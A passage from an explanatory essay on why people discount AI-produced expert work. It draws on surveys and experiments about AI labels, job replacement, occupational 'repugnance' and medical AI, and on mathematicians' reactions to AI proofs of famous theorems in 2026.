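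He explains the choice with a simple model. Let κ be the chance that the AI is right and *p* the worker's confidence in their own answer. A worker who cares only about accuracy switches whenever *p* is below κ. If the evaluator marks workers down for switching, the worker should switch only when

*p* < κ − λ

where λ is the penalty for relying on AI, measured in accuracy.

To see where workers' fears came from, Almog had 93 of the returning workers score profiles of other workers from 0 to 100. He based part of their pay on the actual accuracy of a worker they had scored, which rewarded them for predicting accuracy well. Each extra percentage point of accuracy raised a profile's score by 1 point, and each extra percentage point of switching lowered it by 0.36, so three more switches lowered a score slightly more than one wrong answer did.

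With κ at 85% and λ at 36 points, a worker who expected such evaluators should switch to the AI's answer only when less than 49% sure of their own. A worker who was 70% sure would keep their answer, although under the model the AI's is more likely to be right. In practice, being seen by the specialist had a much smaller effect. Workers who disagreed with the AI switched 64% of the time in private and 56% when the specialist could see.

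The evaluators may have had a reason for their penalty. If two workers both finish with 80% correct, the one who switched less probably got more right unaided. But the evaluators' job was to predict accuracy with AI help, which was lower among the workers who avoided the AI.

Almog also let workers choose a compliment for their public profile. The share who chose a sentence about having confidence in their own judgment was 12% when the feedback would not mention AI and 26% when it would also report whether they used AI more than average. Effort was the most popular choice in both groups, but a smaller share chose it when AI use would be reported. The workers seem to have feared looking unsure of themselves more than looking lazy.

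### Which reasons for the discount are good ones?

As in the example of the mole report, a label can be fair evidence about work that readers cannot fully judge. How much it should count depends on what they can judge for themselves. Suppose that doctors give sound advice with probability *s*, that sound advice reads well with probability *g*, and that faulty advice reads well with probability *h*. After reading advice that reads well, a patient should believe that it is sound with probability

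*sg* / (*sg* + (1 − *s*)*h*)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a patient thinks doctors are right 95% of the time and AI 85%. Correct advice looks right to the patient 90% of the time (*g* = 0.9), and faulty advice 60% of the time (*h* = 0.6). After reading advice that looks right, the patient would be 97% confident in it if it came from a doctor and 89% if it came from AI. If the patient could spot every fault, *h* would be zero and the label would add nothing. Likewise, the label adds nothing about the correctness of a mathematical proof that a computer has checked.

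Several results fit this explanation. Reis's participants gave AI advice lower ratings for reliability, which a patient cannot easily check, but not for clarity, which anyone can judge by reading it. In Yin's experiment, the label had the least effect on people's ratings of whether the reply captured what they had said, which they knew best. PsyPost's *Slapping an AI-generated label on political messages* describes an experiment in which messages shifted support for a policy by nearly 10 percentage points on average, whether the stated author was an AI or a human expert, even though 92% of participants believed the label. Perhaps readers could judge the arguments for themselves.

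But readers can draw the wrong conclusion from a label. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, ran experiments with 4,976 people in the US and the UK. Labeling headlines as AI-generated made them seem less accurate, even when they were true or a human had written them, because readers assumed that an AI had done everything. This is a factual mistake that a more precise label could correct. Expecting worse replies from AI in Yin's experiment would also have been a mistake, since the AI's replies were better.

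Doubts about quality cannot explain the whole discount. *The human-authorship halo* (2025) found that 556 people favoured literary passages with a human label by 13.7 percentage points. The bias was about as large when the label credited "an award-winning AI", which should have reassured anyone worried about quality. (AI models that judged the same passages favoured the human label even more, by 34.3 points.) Schilke and Reimann also found a penalty among people who think AI is accurate, which supports the same conclusion.

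People may also value AI work less because they think it took less effort. Todasco and Cesare's participants guessed that the story took about 148 minutes to write when it was credited to a human, and 6 minutes when it was credited to an AI. Those who guessed a longer time also enjoyed the story more (a correlation of 0.29, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). But people who enjoy a story may assume that it took longer to write. In a 2023 experiment reported in *Bias against AI art can enhance perceptions of human creativity*, labelling pictures as AI work lowered ratings of how expensive and skilful they looked more than it lowered other ratings.

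Effort can be a reasonable clue to the quality of human work, because people who rush tend to make mistakes, but it is a poor clue for a machine that always works fast. A patient who would accept a correct answer that a doctor gave in ten seconds, but not the same answer from an equally fast AI, applies a double standard.

Effort and sincerity may be part of what people want from a personal message. Raj and colleagues found that AI labels lowered ratings partly because the writing seemed less authentic, and in Yin's experiment the label reduced the feeling of connection most. Festor and colleagues describe work by Rubin and others (2025) in which people chose to wait much longer for a human's reply instead of getting an AI's immediately. In *Adolescent and Young Adult Preferences for the Delivery of Caring Contacts* (2026), a young person whose teacher had used AI to write a school recommendation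 said "it hurt a little bit".

A teacher writes a recommendation to show that they know the student and think well of them. If the teacher did not do the thinking, the letter has lost some of its value, however well it reads. The student might be equally hurt to learn that the teacher had copied a template or asked a secretary to write the letter, in which case objecting to an AI-written one would not be a double standard. This objection gives little reason to discount an AI's reading of a scan, because the patient mainly needs to know whether there is a tumour.

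People may also dislike that nobody is accountable for the work. A doctor who signs a report could lose their licence and reputation, which gives the patient some reason to expect care. If the lack of accountability were the main reason for the discount, a doctor's involvement should have reduced it, but the joint label in Reis's experiments did no better than the AI label alone. The professionals in Schilke and Reimann's experiments also lost trust, although they were still accountable for their work.

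Schilke and Reimann attribute their results to legitimacy, meaning whether people see conduct as proper by shared norms. In their account, using AI breaks an expectation that a person will do the work. That expectation may be sensible for a student's essay, which is supposed to show what the student has learned. It is harder to defend for a doctor's paperwork, unless patients would also object to a secretary doing it.

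## How much of the opposition is about jobs?

People may object to AI doing expert work partly because humans need the jobs. Suppose a hospital plans to replace its radiologists with an AI that reads scans. Three people might agree that the AI is as accurate as the radiologists but object to the plan for different reasons. A radiologist would lose her income, her neighbour feels sorry for her and her colleagues, and a patient thinks a human should decide whether somebody has cancer.

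This is replacement, in which AI does a person's job, as opposed to augmentation, in which AI helps a person who keeps the job. Some people oppose replacement because they think the AI is not good enough, a performance-based objection that should fade as AI improves. The patient's objection is principle-based, so it remains however well the AI performs. The radiologist and her neighbour have more to fear from a good AI than from a bad one, because a hospital is unlikely to replace its staff with a program that does not work. If concern about jobs drove most of the opposition, people should become more hostile when they hear that an AI outperforms humans.

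### Expected job losses and actual ones

Americans' main fear about AI is that it will replace jobs, according to TechRadar's *Over half of Americans are concerned about AI in daily life* (August 2026). In a Pew Research Center survey of 37 countries, pessimism about AI's effect on jobs was more common in high-income countries than in middle-income ones, Southern (2026) reports in *More People Expect AI To Cut Jobs Than Add Them, Pew Finds*. In the US, 71% expected AI to lead to fewer jobs, the third-highest share among the countries surveyed, according to TechSpot's *Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market* (2026).

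Far fewer people say they have lost a job to AI themselves. Fortune's *ChatGPT said you'd lose your jobs right now* (2026) describes a nationally representative poll of 1,250 employed US adults. About 3% reported losing a job to AI between 2023 and 2026, while 6% reported moving into a role that AI created and 9% reported receiving a promotion linked to AI. The poll covered only people with jobs, so it missed anyone who had lost a job to AI and not found another.

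AI may have hurt pay more than employment. *Nearly a third of workers admit to sabotaging their company's AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes research by the investment firm Apollo on 321 US occupations. After 2023, real wage growth in the occupations most exposed to AI slowed by 6.7 percentage points relative to less exposed ones, with no reliable change in employment. The slowdown was 4.1 points for managers and professionals, and the best-paid quarter of occupations showed no clear effect. Apollo measured exposure using data from only one AI company, Anthropic. A review of the wider research found little evidence of economy-wide losses in jobs or wages.

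None of this shows whether worry about jobs affects what people think of an AI's diagnosis or legal opinion. Someone can expect AI to destroy jobs and still want the most accurate reading of their own scan. Qin and colleagues found higher acceptance of AI in countries with low unemployment, but that is at most weak evidence of such an effect.

### Asking the public about 940 occupations

Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School tried to separate the two kinds of objection in *Performance or Principle* (2025). They surveyed 2,357 US adults who matched the population on age, gender, ethnicity and political affiliation. Each person rated ten occupations, picked at random from 940, after reading each one's title and description from O*NET, a US government database. That gave 23,570 ratings, or about 25 per occupation.

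In *Morally Repugnant AI?*, Downes, Cranefield and Wu (2026) asked participants whether, given current capabilities, AI should assist workers with the core tasks of a job, and whether it should fully automate those tasks. Participants then answered again while imagining an AI that could outperform humans at the core tasks "at a much lower cost". The share of occupations that a majority supported automating was 30.0% with current AI and 58.3% with the imagined AI.

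About 94% favoured using today's AI to help human workers, and nearly 96% favoured using a better AI to do so, according to SUFE's *People Are Mostly OK With AI Taking Over Many Jobs* (2026), the university's repost of a Harvard Business School article.

The rise from 30% to 58% is hard to explain if most opposition comes from concern about jobs. A cheaper and better AI would put more people out of work, yet participants became more willing to let it. For roughly a quarter of occupations, sympathy for the workers was not enough to keep a majority opposed once participants assumed the AI was good and cheap. Participants' fear for their own jobs can't have played much part, because a person who rates ten occupations out of 940 has only about a 1% chance of rating their own.

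The 30% and 58% are shares of occupations, though, so a common job like file clerk counts the same as a rarer one. One or two raters can also change how an occupation is classified, since 13 of 25 make a majority. These errors should partly cancel out across 940 occupations, but the result for any single occupation is rough.

### The repugnance scale

People who would oppose using AI in a job even if it performed perfectly might still object only mildly. To measure how strongly people felt that using AI in a job was wrong in itself, Friis and Riley asked participants to rate seven statements from 1 to 7. One was that the job "should remain off-limits to machines" however good AI gets. Another was about feeling betrayed after learning that someone had used AI in the job. A person's repugnance score is the average of their seven ratings, and an occupation's score is the average across everyone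 who rated it.

Friis and Riley then calculated a 95% confidence interval for each occupation. They called automating the occupation morally repugnant if the whole interval lay above 4, the midpoint, and morally permissible if it all lay below 4. If the interval included 4, they called the public ambivalent. About 12% of occupations were repugnant. *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026) lists the scores at both ends of the scale:

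| Highest repugnance | Score | Lowest repugnance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clergy | 5.91 | File clerks | 2.17 |
| Childcare workers | 5.86 | Search marketing strategists | 2.31 |
| Marriage and family therapists | 5.64 | Transportation planners | 2.38 |
| Administrative law judges | 5.62 | Switchboard operators | 2.52 |
| Athletes | 5.52 | Biostatisticians | 2.54 |

The public does not object to automating a job just because it requires long training. People found automating judges' work repugnant but had little objection to automating biostatisticians' work, though both jobs require expertise. Childcare requires less formal training than either, but people found automating it almost as repugnant as automating the work of clergy.

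The 12% also depends on the number of raters. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 1.5, the average of 25 scores has a margin of error of about ±0.6. An occupation that averages 4.4 therefore counts as ambivalent, though people on the whole lean towards finding its automation repugnant. With 250 raters per occupation, the margin would shrink to about ±0.2, and more occupations would fall clearly on one side or the other.

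The highest scores probably have several causes. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *What will remain for people to do* distinguishes preference limits on automation, where people prefer what a human makes or does, from moral limits, where a task calls for a human's moral judgment. Athletes seem to fall under preference limits. Cars are already faster than any sprinter, which wrongs nobody, but people watch races to see what humans can do. Judges seem closer to a moral limit. People can agree with a statement such as "this job should remain off-limits to machines" for either reason.

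### Ability and acceptance do not match

Friis and Riley also sorted jobs into four zones by combining repugnance with what AI can do now. In the "moral friction" zone, AI is capable but people reject it. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace* gives school psychologists and fraud examiners as examples. In the "latent" zone, people would accept AI but it cannot yet do the job well, as with cashiers and conveyor operators. The other two zones hold jobs where AI is both capable and accepted, and jobs where it is neither.

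Better AI would quickly move occupations out of the latent zone, where only AI's lack of ability holds back automation. For jobs that AI now does badly and that people would not hand over anyway, better AI would only add to the friction. Arguments about a double standard should therefore become more common as AI improves, even if nobody's attitude changes.

The occupations that the public protects tend to pay more and employ a disproportionate share of White and female workers. Friis and Riley warn that resistance to AI could therefore reinforce economic and racial inequality while partly reducing inequality between men and women. Because the principle mostly protects well-paid work, people may appear to be defending status, although childcare, one of the most protected occupations, pays poorly.

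### What a hypothetical question leaves out

Riley himself doubts that people would give the same answers once more is at stake. "Maybe people won't be as comfortable when it actually starts happening", he says in the article that SUFE reposted. The survey did not ask people about their own jobs or specify what would happen to the workers. A person who agrees that AI should do the work of transportation planners may be imagining that the planners would move to other jobs.

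The imagined AI was also both better and cheaper. People who care mainly about price would have changed their answers along with those who care mainly about quality, so the rise from 30% to 58% is not purely a response to performance. Everyone answered about current AI first and better AI second, which may have suggested that their answer should change. Some people may also not have believed in the imagined AI, and so kept an objection that looks like one of principle but is really about performance.

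*The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* suggests firmer opposition than Friis and Riley's results do. Most participants did not oppose using AI, but most of those who did said their views would stay the same even if AI proved beneficial. The two findings are compatible because Friis and Riley counted occupations with majority support, and a minority could have a fixed objection to AI in every occupation without changing which ones had a majority. People can also be wrong about whether they would change their minds.

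### Fears in 20 countries

Attitudes in the US may not be typical. Dong, Conway and colleagues (2026), in *Fears about Artificial Intelligence across 20 countries and six domains of application*, surveyed 500 people in each of 20 countries about AI doctors, judges, managers, care workers, religious workers and journalists. They proposed that people fear AI in a job when they think it lacks the human qualities the job needs.

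Participants rated how much each occupation requires eight qualities: warmth, sincerity, tolerance, fairness, competence, determination, intelligence and imagination. They also rated how much of each quality AI could show at its full potential, and how much they feared seeing AI in each occupation. For each participant and occupation, the team counted how many of the eight qualities AI could show as much as the occupation required.

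The workshop version of *Fears about Artificial Intelligence* reports that average fear was highest in India, Saudi Arabia and the US, at more than 64 on a 100-point scale, and lowest in Turkey, Japan and China, at less than 53. AI judges were the most or second-most feared in all 20 countries, and AI journalists were the least or second-least feared in 17.

People who thought AI could meet more of the requirements feared it slightly less. Fear fell by about one point for each additional requirement, so a person who thought AI met all eight would be about eight points less afraid than one who thought it met none. The number of requirements met explained 0.4% of the variation in individual fear. It explained 40% of the variation in national averages, but averaging 500 people's answers removes most of the differences between individuals, and the team had not planned this analysis in advance.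 The theory is more useful for predicting which AI occupations will alarm a country than which people will be alarmed.

It also underestimated the fear of AI judges. Friis and Riley's American participants placed administrative law judges among the jobs where AI would be most repugnant, so judging stands out in two surveys that used different methods. Doubts about fairness and competence do not fully explain this. People may also think that only another person has the right to judge them, and no test of an AI's legal accuracy could resolve that objection.

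Dong and colleagues did not ask why participants were afraid, so some may have been thinking of judges and doctors losing work. But concern about jobs is a poor explanation for why fear varied by occupation, because journalists can lose their jobs to AI as easily as judges can, and participants feared AI journalists least.

### Other people's jobs and one's own

The radiologist and her neighbour, from the example above, may want different things. Granulo, Fuchs and Puntoni (2019), in *Psychological reactions to human versus robotic job replacement*, found that people judge the replacement of workers differently when they imagine being those workers. They ran 11 studies with more than 2,000 people in Europe and North America, according to the Technical University of Munich's *Employees less upset at being replaced by robots than by other people* (2019).

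In the main scenario, a firm has to cut costs and can replace its employees with either new employees or robots. Boston University's *Do people prefer being replaced by a robot* (2019) explains that participants were randomly assigned to take the view of an observer or of an employee about to lose the job. *People prefer their jobs to be taken by robots, not other workers* (Reynolds, 2019) reports that 67% of observers preferred human replacements, compared with only 40% of those who imagined losing their own job. The same reversal appeared in measures of sadness, anger and frustration.

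The observers' preference for a human replacement is easy to defend, because the job passes to someone else if a new employee takes over the work but disappears if a robot does. Workers' preference for being replaced by a robot has more to do with self-respect. They compare themselves less with machines than with other people, so being replaced by a robot threatens their self-worth less. They also saw the robot as the greater threat to their economic future, but the threat to their self-worth mattered more. The team found the same effects among people who had recently become unemployed.

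Self-interest therefore doesn't always make people hostile to machines, and the people most hostile to replacement may be those with no job at risk. But losing out to a machine is only a comfort if people don't compare themselves with it. That may be harder for experts whose standing rests on being good at something an AI now does better. In 2019, robots mostly made people think of factory work, but a lawyer in 2026 may be competing with a program that writes the same memo.

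Later experiments included occupations closer to that situation. ScienceBlog's *AI Job Losses Trigger Different Spending Than Human Layoffs* describes studies of junior programmers threatened by ChatGPT, along with warehouse workers and restaurant servers. In one study, participants actually lost their place in a task to either an AI or a person. Those who lost it to AI showed a stronger preference for Nike hats with prominent logos, while those who lost it to a person gave more to educational charities. People can buy conspicuous logos to restore their standing, so the result may suggest that losing out to AI hurts people's pride more than Granulo's team found, though a preference for a hat is only indirect evidence of how someone feels.

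### AI as an assistant or as a replacement

Some experiments describe the same system to some people as a replacement and to others as an assistant, which could show how much of the opposition is about replacement. Few of these experiments cover expert work, and most of those are about medicine.

The largest is by Kühne, Jacobsen and colleagues (2025), in *Attitudes Toward AI Usage in Patient Health Care*. Between December 2023 and February 2024, they had 3,030 people in Germany read about a city hospital that uses AI to relieve its doctors. In some versions, the AI worked with the doctors, who made the decisions and told the patients. In others, the AI decided alone and told the patients itself. The versions also varied in how often the AI was wrong compared with doctors, what it cost, and whether doctors could trace and monitor its decisions. For diagnosis, the changes had these effects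 on support for using the AI, measured on a 7-point scale:

| Change in the description | Effect on support (points) |
|---|---|
| AI decides alone instead of working with doctors | −0.41 |
| AI is wrong more often than doctors instead of equally often | −0.78 |
| AI is wrong less often than doctors instead of equally often | +0.70 |
| Doctors cannot trace or monitor the AI, instead of doing both | −0.86 |
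| Costs double instead of staying the same | −0.47 |

The effect of letting the AI decide alone (−0.41) is small, about *d* = −0.22 with a standard deviation of 1.9. If the effects add up, an AI that decides alone but errs less often than doctors would get more support than one that works with doctors and errs as often as they do (+0.70 − 0.41 = +0.29). On average, people would then give up a doctor's involvement for greater accuracy, much as Friis and Riley's participants did for most occupations.

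Surveys that ask directly tend to find a much larger gap. *Impact of AI-Assisted Diagnosis on American Patients' Trust* (Chen and Cui, 2025) cites a study in which 94% of patients would accept AI assistance in skin cancer screening but only 41% would accept AI alone. In another study, on neurosurgery, the figures were 47.7% and 17.7%. People who consider both options side by side may exaggerate the contrast, whereas Kühne's participants saw only one version for diagnosis and one for treatment.

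People can be put off by AI even when it only assists a doctor. In June 2024 Chen and Cui showed 1,762 US adults the profile of an average doctor and asked how inclined they would be to seek the doctor's help, scored from 0 to 1. The average was 0.63 when the profile said that the doctor did not use AI, 0.50 when it did not mention AI, 0.34 when the doctor used AI moderately and 0.30 when the doctor used it extensively. The drop from no mention of AI to moderate use was four times the drop from moderate to extensive use. Similarly, *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence* found no reliable difference in how people saw doctors who used AI for paperwork, diagnosis or treatment.

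These results are compatible with the 94% support for augmentation in Friis and Riley's survey, which asked whether AI should help a profession in general. Chen and Cui's participants were choosing a doctor for themselves, and a person can approve of AI in medicine and still prefer a doctor who doesn't use it. Concern about jobs cannot easily explain that preference, since nobody loses a job when a doctor uses AI.

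Patients who oppose replacing doctors with AI mostly give reasons to do with their own care. In *Expectations and concerns of primary healthcare patients in rural areas*, a 2026 survey in Poland, almost 45% said AI cannot replace the doctor, and their main concern was losing direct contact with one. In *Current patient attitudes to artificial intelligence applications in radiology*, patients rated the usefulness and safety of AI at 3.4 on a scale from 1 (oppose) to 5 (favour), but rated dealing with AI instead of doctors at 1.7.

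The medical experiments also varied who makes the decision, but not whether anyone loses a job. Kühne's description doesn't mention the hospital dismissing doctors. To isolate concern for workers, researchers would have to hold the AI's role constant and vary only whether the staff keep their jobs. *From Assistance to Autonomy*, a newer study whose protocol appeared in September 2026, will ask Romanian adults about facial surgery with increasing AI involvement, so it too will vary the division of work.

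### Professionals and the people they serve

If self-interest explained most of the opposition, professionals would be more hostile to AI in their work than their patients, clients and students are. To test this, researchers would have to ask both groups the same question, which they rarely do.

*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) reports survey answers on how much of various activities AI should take over. People chose complete automation in 10.4% of answers about medicine, 11.1% about workplace and professional support, and 10.0% about mental health. People who trusted AI more wanted more automation, by about half a point on a five-point scale for each extra point of trust.

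Workers can be willing to hand over parts of their own jobs. In *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), US workers rated the automation of 844 tasks from their own occupations. They were positive about automating 46.1% of the tasks, even after considering the risk of losing their jobs, mainly because it would give them more time for valuable work. About 28% of the workers expressed fears. These figures do not show that workers are keener on automation than the public, because they concern tasks instead of whole jobs. A doctor may be glad to let AI write her referral letters because it leaves her more time for patients.

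Academics and communications professionals interviewed by Downes and colleagues drew such lines within their own work when deciding what to use AI for. One academic would let AI produce the key points for a lecture but not write all of it, because "that wouldn't be my contribution". Another would use it to learn software but not to write text for other people, which he felt would be dishonest. The interviewees worried more about authenticity and honesty than about income, although people may prefer to give an interviewer a reason that sounds nobler.

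Evidence on teachers is thinner. In June 2026 the Russian teachers' newspaper *Uchitelskaya Gazeta* reported a poll of 3,000 working-age Russians by the recruitment company SuperJob. Across all occupations, 49% said they did not fear AI, 13% said they did, and 38% found it difficult to say. Teachers were among the least afraid. But people who don't fear AI may still disapprove of it, and most of the Greek teachers did not want it as a grader.

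Fear of competition does not seem to be the main reason Australian dermatologists set a high standard for diagnostic AI. They set a lower standard for AI used by non-specialist health workers, who might use it to take over some of the dermatologists' work. A profession worried mainly about competition would have set a higher standard for those workers' AI.

### Workers who say they resist AI

Several widely reported surveys suggest that resistance to AI at work is common and that fear of replacement drives it. Lichtenberg describes two of these surveys, both run by companies with something to sell.

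Writer, which sells AI to businesses, and the research firm Workplace Intelligence surveyed 2,400 people in the US, the UK and Europe in April 2026, half of them senior executives. Of the employees, 29% admitted sabotaging their company's AI strategy, and 30% of those, or about 9% of the employees, said the main reason was fear of losing their job. "Sabotage" included deliberately producing poor work to make AI look bad, but also putting company information into unapproved AI tools, which is hardly resistance to AI.

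Software Finder, a marketplace for business software, surveyed 1,005 US workers in June 2026. Half said they were actively resisting new AI tools, and 45% said they were holding back because they feared becoming replaceable. Resisters earned an average of $65,645, compared with $81,526 for those who embraced AI. As Lichtenberg points out, managers and others with secure, well-paid jobs are more likely to adopt AI in the first place, so the gap doesn't by itself show that adopting it raises pay.

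Workers also resist AI for reasons that have little to do with losing their jobs. Only 16% of Software Finder's respondents thought their company was adopting AI for its real value to the business rather than because of hype or competition. Harvard professors Das Narayandas and Shunyuan Zhang argue that employees avoid AI because it threatens how capable they feel, according to HCAMag's *Why employees fake AI adoption, and how you can win them over*. This fits Almog's experiment, in which freelancers avoided looking dependent on an AI even though it was not going to take their work.

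### Does self-interest discredit an objection?

If the radiologist from the opening example tells the hospital board that the AI is unsafe, one could argue that the board should discount her claim because she might have made it even if it were false.

How much a board should discount a doctor's warning that an AI is unsafe depends on how much her self-interest affects what she says. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the board thinks the AI is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. A doctor with nothing at stake would call an unsafe AI unsafe 80% of the time and a safe one unsafe 10% of the time. Her warning should make the board 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.1) = 89% confident that the AI is unsafe. A doctor who fears for her job might call an unsafe AI unsafe 90% of the time and a safe one unsafe 60% of the time. Her warning is weaker evidence, but it should still raise the board's confidence from 50%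 to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 60%.

The other answer is that her motives are irrelevant. If she says that the AI misses tumours in dense breast tissue, the board can check that on past scans, and the result will be the same whatever she hoped to gain. People with a stake in the work also tend to know the most about it, so ignoring them would exclude the best-informed critics. And if the board gave her claims less weight because of her interest, it would have to do the same for everyone else with one, including the company selling the AI, which benefits from calling it safe, and the hospital, which would save on salaries.

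Both answers can be right, because self-interest is a reason to discount claims that others must take on trust, but not reasons that they can check. The radiologist may also be making no claim about accuracy. If she says that she will lose her living after 20 years of training, she is openly objecting on her own behalf, and what she says is true. That gives her a case for notice, compensation or retraining, but it gives patients no reason to doubt the AI's reading of a scan.

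Some resistance to AI is a way of bargaining. In *Labor as Capital* (2026), Zoë Cullen, Danielle Li and Shengwu Li study workers who hold back knowledge that could train an AI to replace them. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute, such resistance can arise whenever a new system shifts knowledge, bargaining power or control over the work. An expert may think highly of AI and still refuse to explain her methods to a system that her employer will own, because she objects to giving away something valuable for nothing.

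Self-interest is most harmful when people present an objection about jobs as one about quality. The radiologist can avoid being suspected of this by saying in advance how accurate the AI would have to be for her to accept it, and by accepting the same test for herself and her colleagues. If the AI passes and she then asks for a higher score, her concern probably wasn't accuracy. Mathematicians who worry about their careers face the same suspicion when they criticize AI proofs. The radiologist's neighbour and the patient are harder to accuse of self-interest, since neither would lose any income, but they too could be asked what evidence would change their minds, and the patient might truthfully answer that none would.

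## Why did mathematicians object when AI proved famous theorems?

Patients can rarely tell whether a scan has been read correctly, so any objection to AI in medicine may hide a doubt about accuracy. In mathematics, a computer can settle much of that doubt by checking a formal proof, which is written in a computer language in enough detail for a program to confirm that every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. In 2026 AI proved several theorems that mathematicians had tried to prove for decades, and formal proofs put the most famous of them beyond reasonable doubt. Thousands of mathematicians protested anyway, and most of their complaints were not about mistakes.

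### From May to November 2026

In May an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. On 2 June a working group of 16 researchers published the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany, Chavarri Villarello et al., 2026), which grew out of a conference in the Netherlands the previous September. The International Mathematical Union endorsed it, and more than 2,600 people have signed it.

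On 8 September OpenAI published a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. It showed that the speeds in the equations can become infinite even when the outside force on the fluid is smooth. The problem was one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. Three days later, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, issued a protest that Tao (2026) posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. It gathered more than 7,200 signatures within five days. Howlett (2026), in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*, called that week perhaps the most consequential in the history of mathematics.

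On 6 October OpenAI released hundreds of results at once. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that *Quanta Magazine* counted 377. *Mathematics has changed. Let's act like it*, by the number theorist Frank Calegari (2026), refers to more than 700 papers.

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and its model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers. The same day he and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result than OpenAI's, as Williams reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026).

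### What the computer checks settled

Alpöge released his proof as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for writing formal proofs. Volunteers checked it within a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four things they confirmed:

1. The statement is the right one. Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics written in Lean, already contained a version of the hypothesis that experts had examined.
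2. The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it and got the same output.
3. The code proves that statement and not an easier one. Two separate tools compared them.
4. The steps are valid. Several independent programs checked them, in case Lean itself had a bug.

Claude had written one of those checking programs, according to 虎嗅网's *Lean与Mathlib联合确认Anthropic数学家Alpöge的黎曼猜想证明通过形式化验证* (2026), but outsiders had written others.

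Alpöge published no version in ordinary mathematical prose. Landymore reported in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that Alpöge first said one would run to more than 250,000 pages, then admitted he was joking and that the real length was about 60,000. On the day of his announcement, a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis by Alessandro Masullo also appeared, written by hand over many years. Within hours, readers using AI models had reported problems in it. Mathematicians could therefore be more confident in the AI proof, which nobody could read, than in Masullo's.

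This confidence applies only to results with a formal proof. Calegari wrote that some of OpenAI's October papers were wrong, so doubts about those papers were reasonable.

### Answers without understanding

The medallists' main argument is that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. Solving a famous problem used to be a sure sign that somebody had a new idea. Other mathematicians then studied the idea, simplified it and connected it to older work until it could go into a textbook. If companies use AI to produce answers faster than anyone can absorb them, mathematicians will know that more statements are true without knowing why.

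Peter Scholze, one of the 25, had made a similar point about the Leiden Declaration in IMA's *AI is challenging the core values of mathematics*. He compared mathematical ideas to children, who need years of care from people. *If math is more than proof, we need to better celebrate* (Sanderson, 2026) proposed giving good explanations the academic credit that new proofs have had, because a proof no longer guarantees that anyone understands the theorem.

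Calegari shared the goal but thought the alarm was excessive. OpenAI's October papers addressed very little of the Langlands program, a vast network of conjectures that links number theory to other fields. He argued that even settling all of it would not have "solved" number theory, just as the periodic table did not solve chemistry.

Critics of AI seemed to change their argument as AI improved. In February 2026, Martin Hairer said that he had seen no plausible example of a language model producing a genuinely new idea, and that mathematics was "quite 'safe'", according to Computational Complexity (2026). In September he signed a declaration that AI could solve major outstanding problems and that this was harmful. Unlike the old objection, the new one grew stronger as AI improved. But the Leiden working group had already listed understanding among the values of mathematics in June, when it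 was also warning politicians not to believe the hype about AI. Hairer's two positions are also compatible, since an answer can be correct and important without giving people an idea they can use.

### Two earlier proofs by computer

Mathematicians made the complaint about understanding long before AI could prove theorems. The four colour theorem states that any map can be coloured with four colours so that neighbouring regions differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken of the University of Illinois proved it in 1976 in two stages. First they showed that the smallest map needing five colours, if there were one, would have to contain at least one of nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions. Then they used a computer for more than 1,000 hours to confirm that any map that needed five colours and contained one of these arrangements could be turned into a smaller map that also needed five. There could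 therefore be no smallest map needing five colours, so no map needs five colours.

Some mathematicians doubted that the computer-assisted proof of the four color theorem was correct. Robin Wilson's history *Four Colors Suffice* (2002) describes a lecture after which older listeners distrusted the computer, while younger ones distrusted the hundreds of pages of work done by hand. Others disliked the proof even if it was right. Frank Bonsall wrote in 1982 that nobody could personally understand an argument when part of it was hidden inside a computer. Paul Halmos complained in 1990 that mathematicians had learned almost nothing from the proof.

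Appel and Haken were academics who published in a journal under their own names and had no product to sell. Mathematicians still made the objection that the medallists would make 50 years later, so it cannot be only a reaction to AI companies. Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof of the four-colour theorem in 2005, which settled doubts about whether the theorem had been proved correctly but could not address Halmos's objection.

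The Kepler conjecture says that no arrangement of equal spheres fills space more densely than the one grocers use for oranges. In 1998 Thomas Hales, helped by his student Samuel Ferguson, announced a proof that combined some 250 pages of text with very large computer calculations. After about four years of work, the 12 referees assigned by the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, reported that they were 99% certain the proof was correct but could not check all the calculations. The journal published the written part in 2005. Hales was dissatisfied with 99% and led a project to write a formal proof, which his team finished in 2014.

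Nobody had measured how certain referees usually are about a long proof written by hand, so it is unclear whether 99% certainty about Hales's proof was unusually low. Alfred Kempe's shorter attempt to prove the four colour theorem, published in 1879, contained an error that went unnoticed for 11 years. Like MYCIN's makers, Hales's critics set a standard for work done by computer before anyone had measured whether human experts met it.

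The formal proof largely ended the argument over Kepler's conjecture, because that argument was mostly about correctness. Much of the argument over the Riemann hypothesis, however, came after the formal proof.

### Credit and the conduct of companies

Many of the complaints in 2026 were about how AI companies behaved. The Leiden working group warned that AI models often return results without citing the human work they draw on. Calegari thought OpenAI's October papers contained "tremendous ideas" but called them "atrociously written" and said they violated the field's expectations about attribution. In AFP's *Mathematicians say 'don't believe hype' on AI capabilities* (2026), Michael Harris, a member of the Leiden group, said the companies were using mathematics to attract investment in a "competition to the death".

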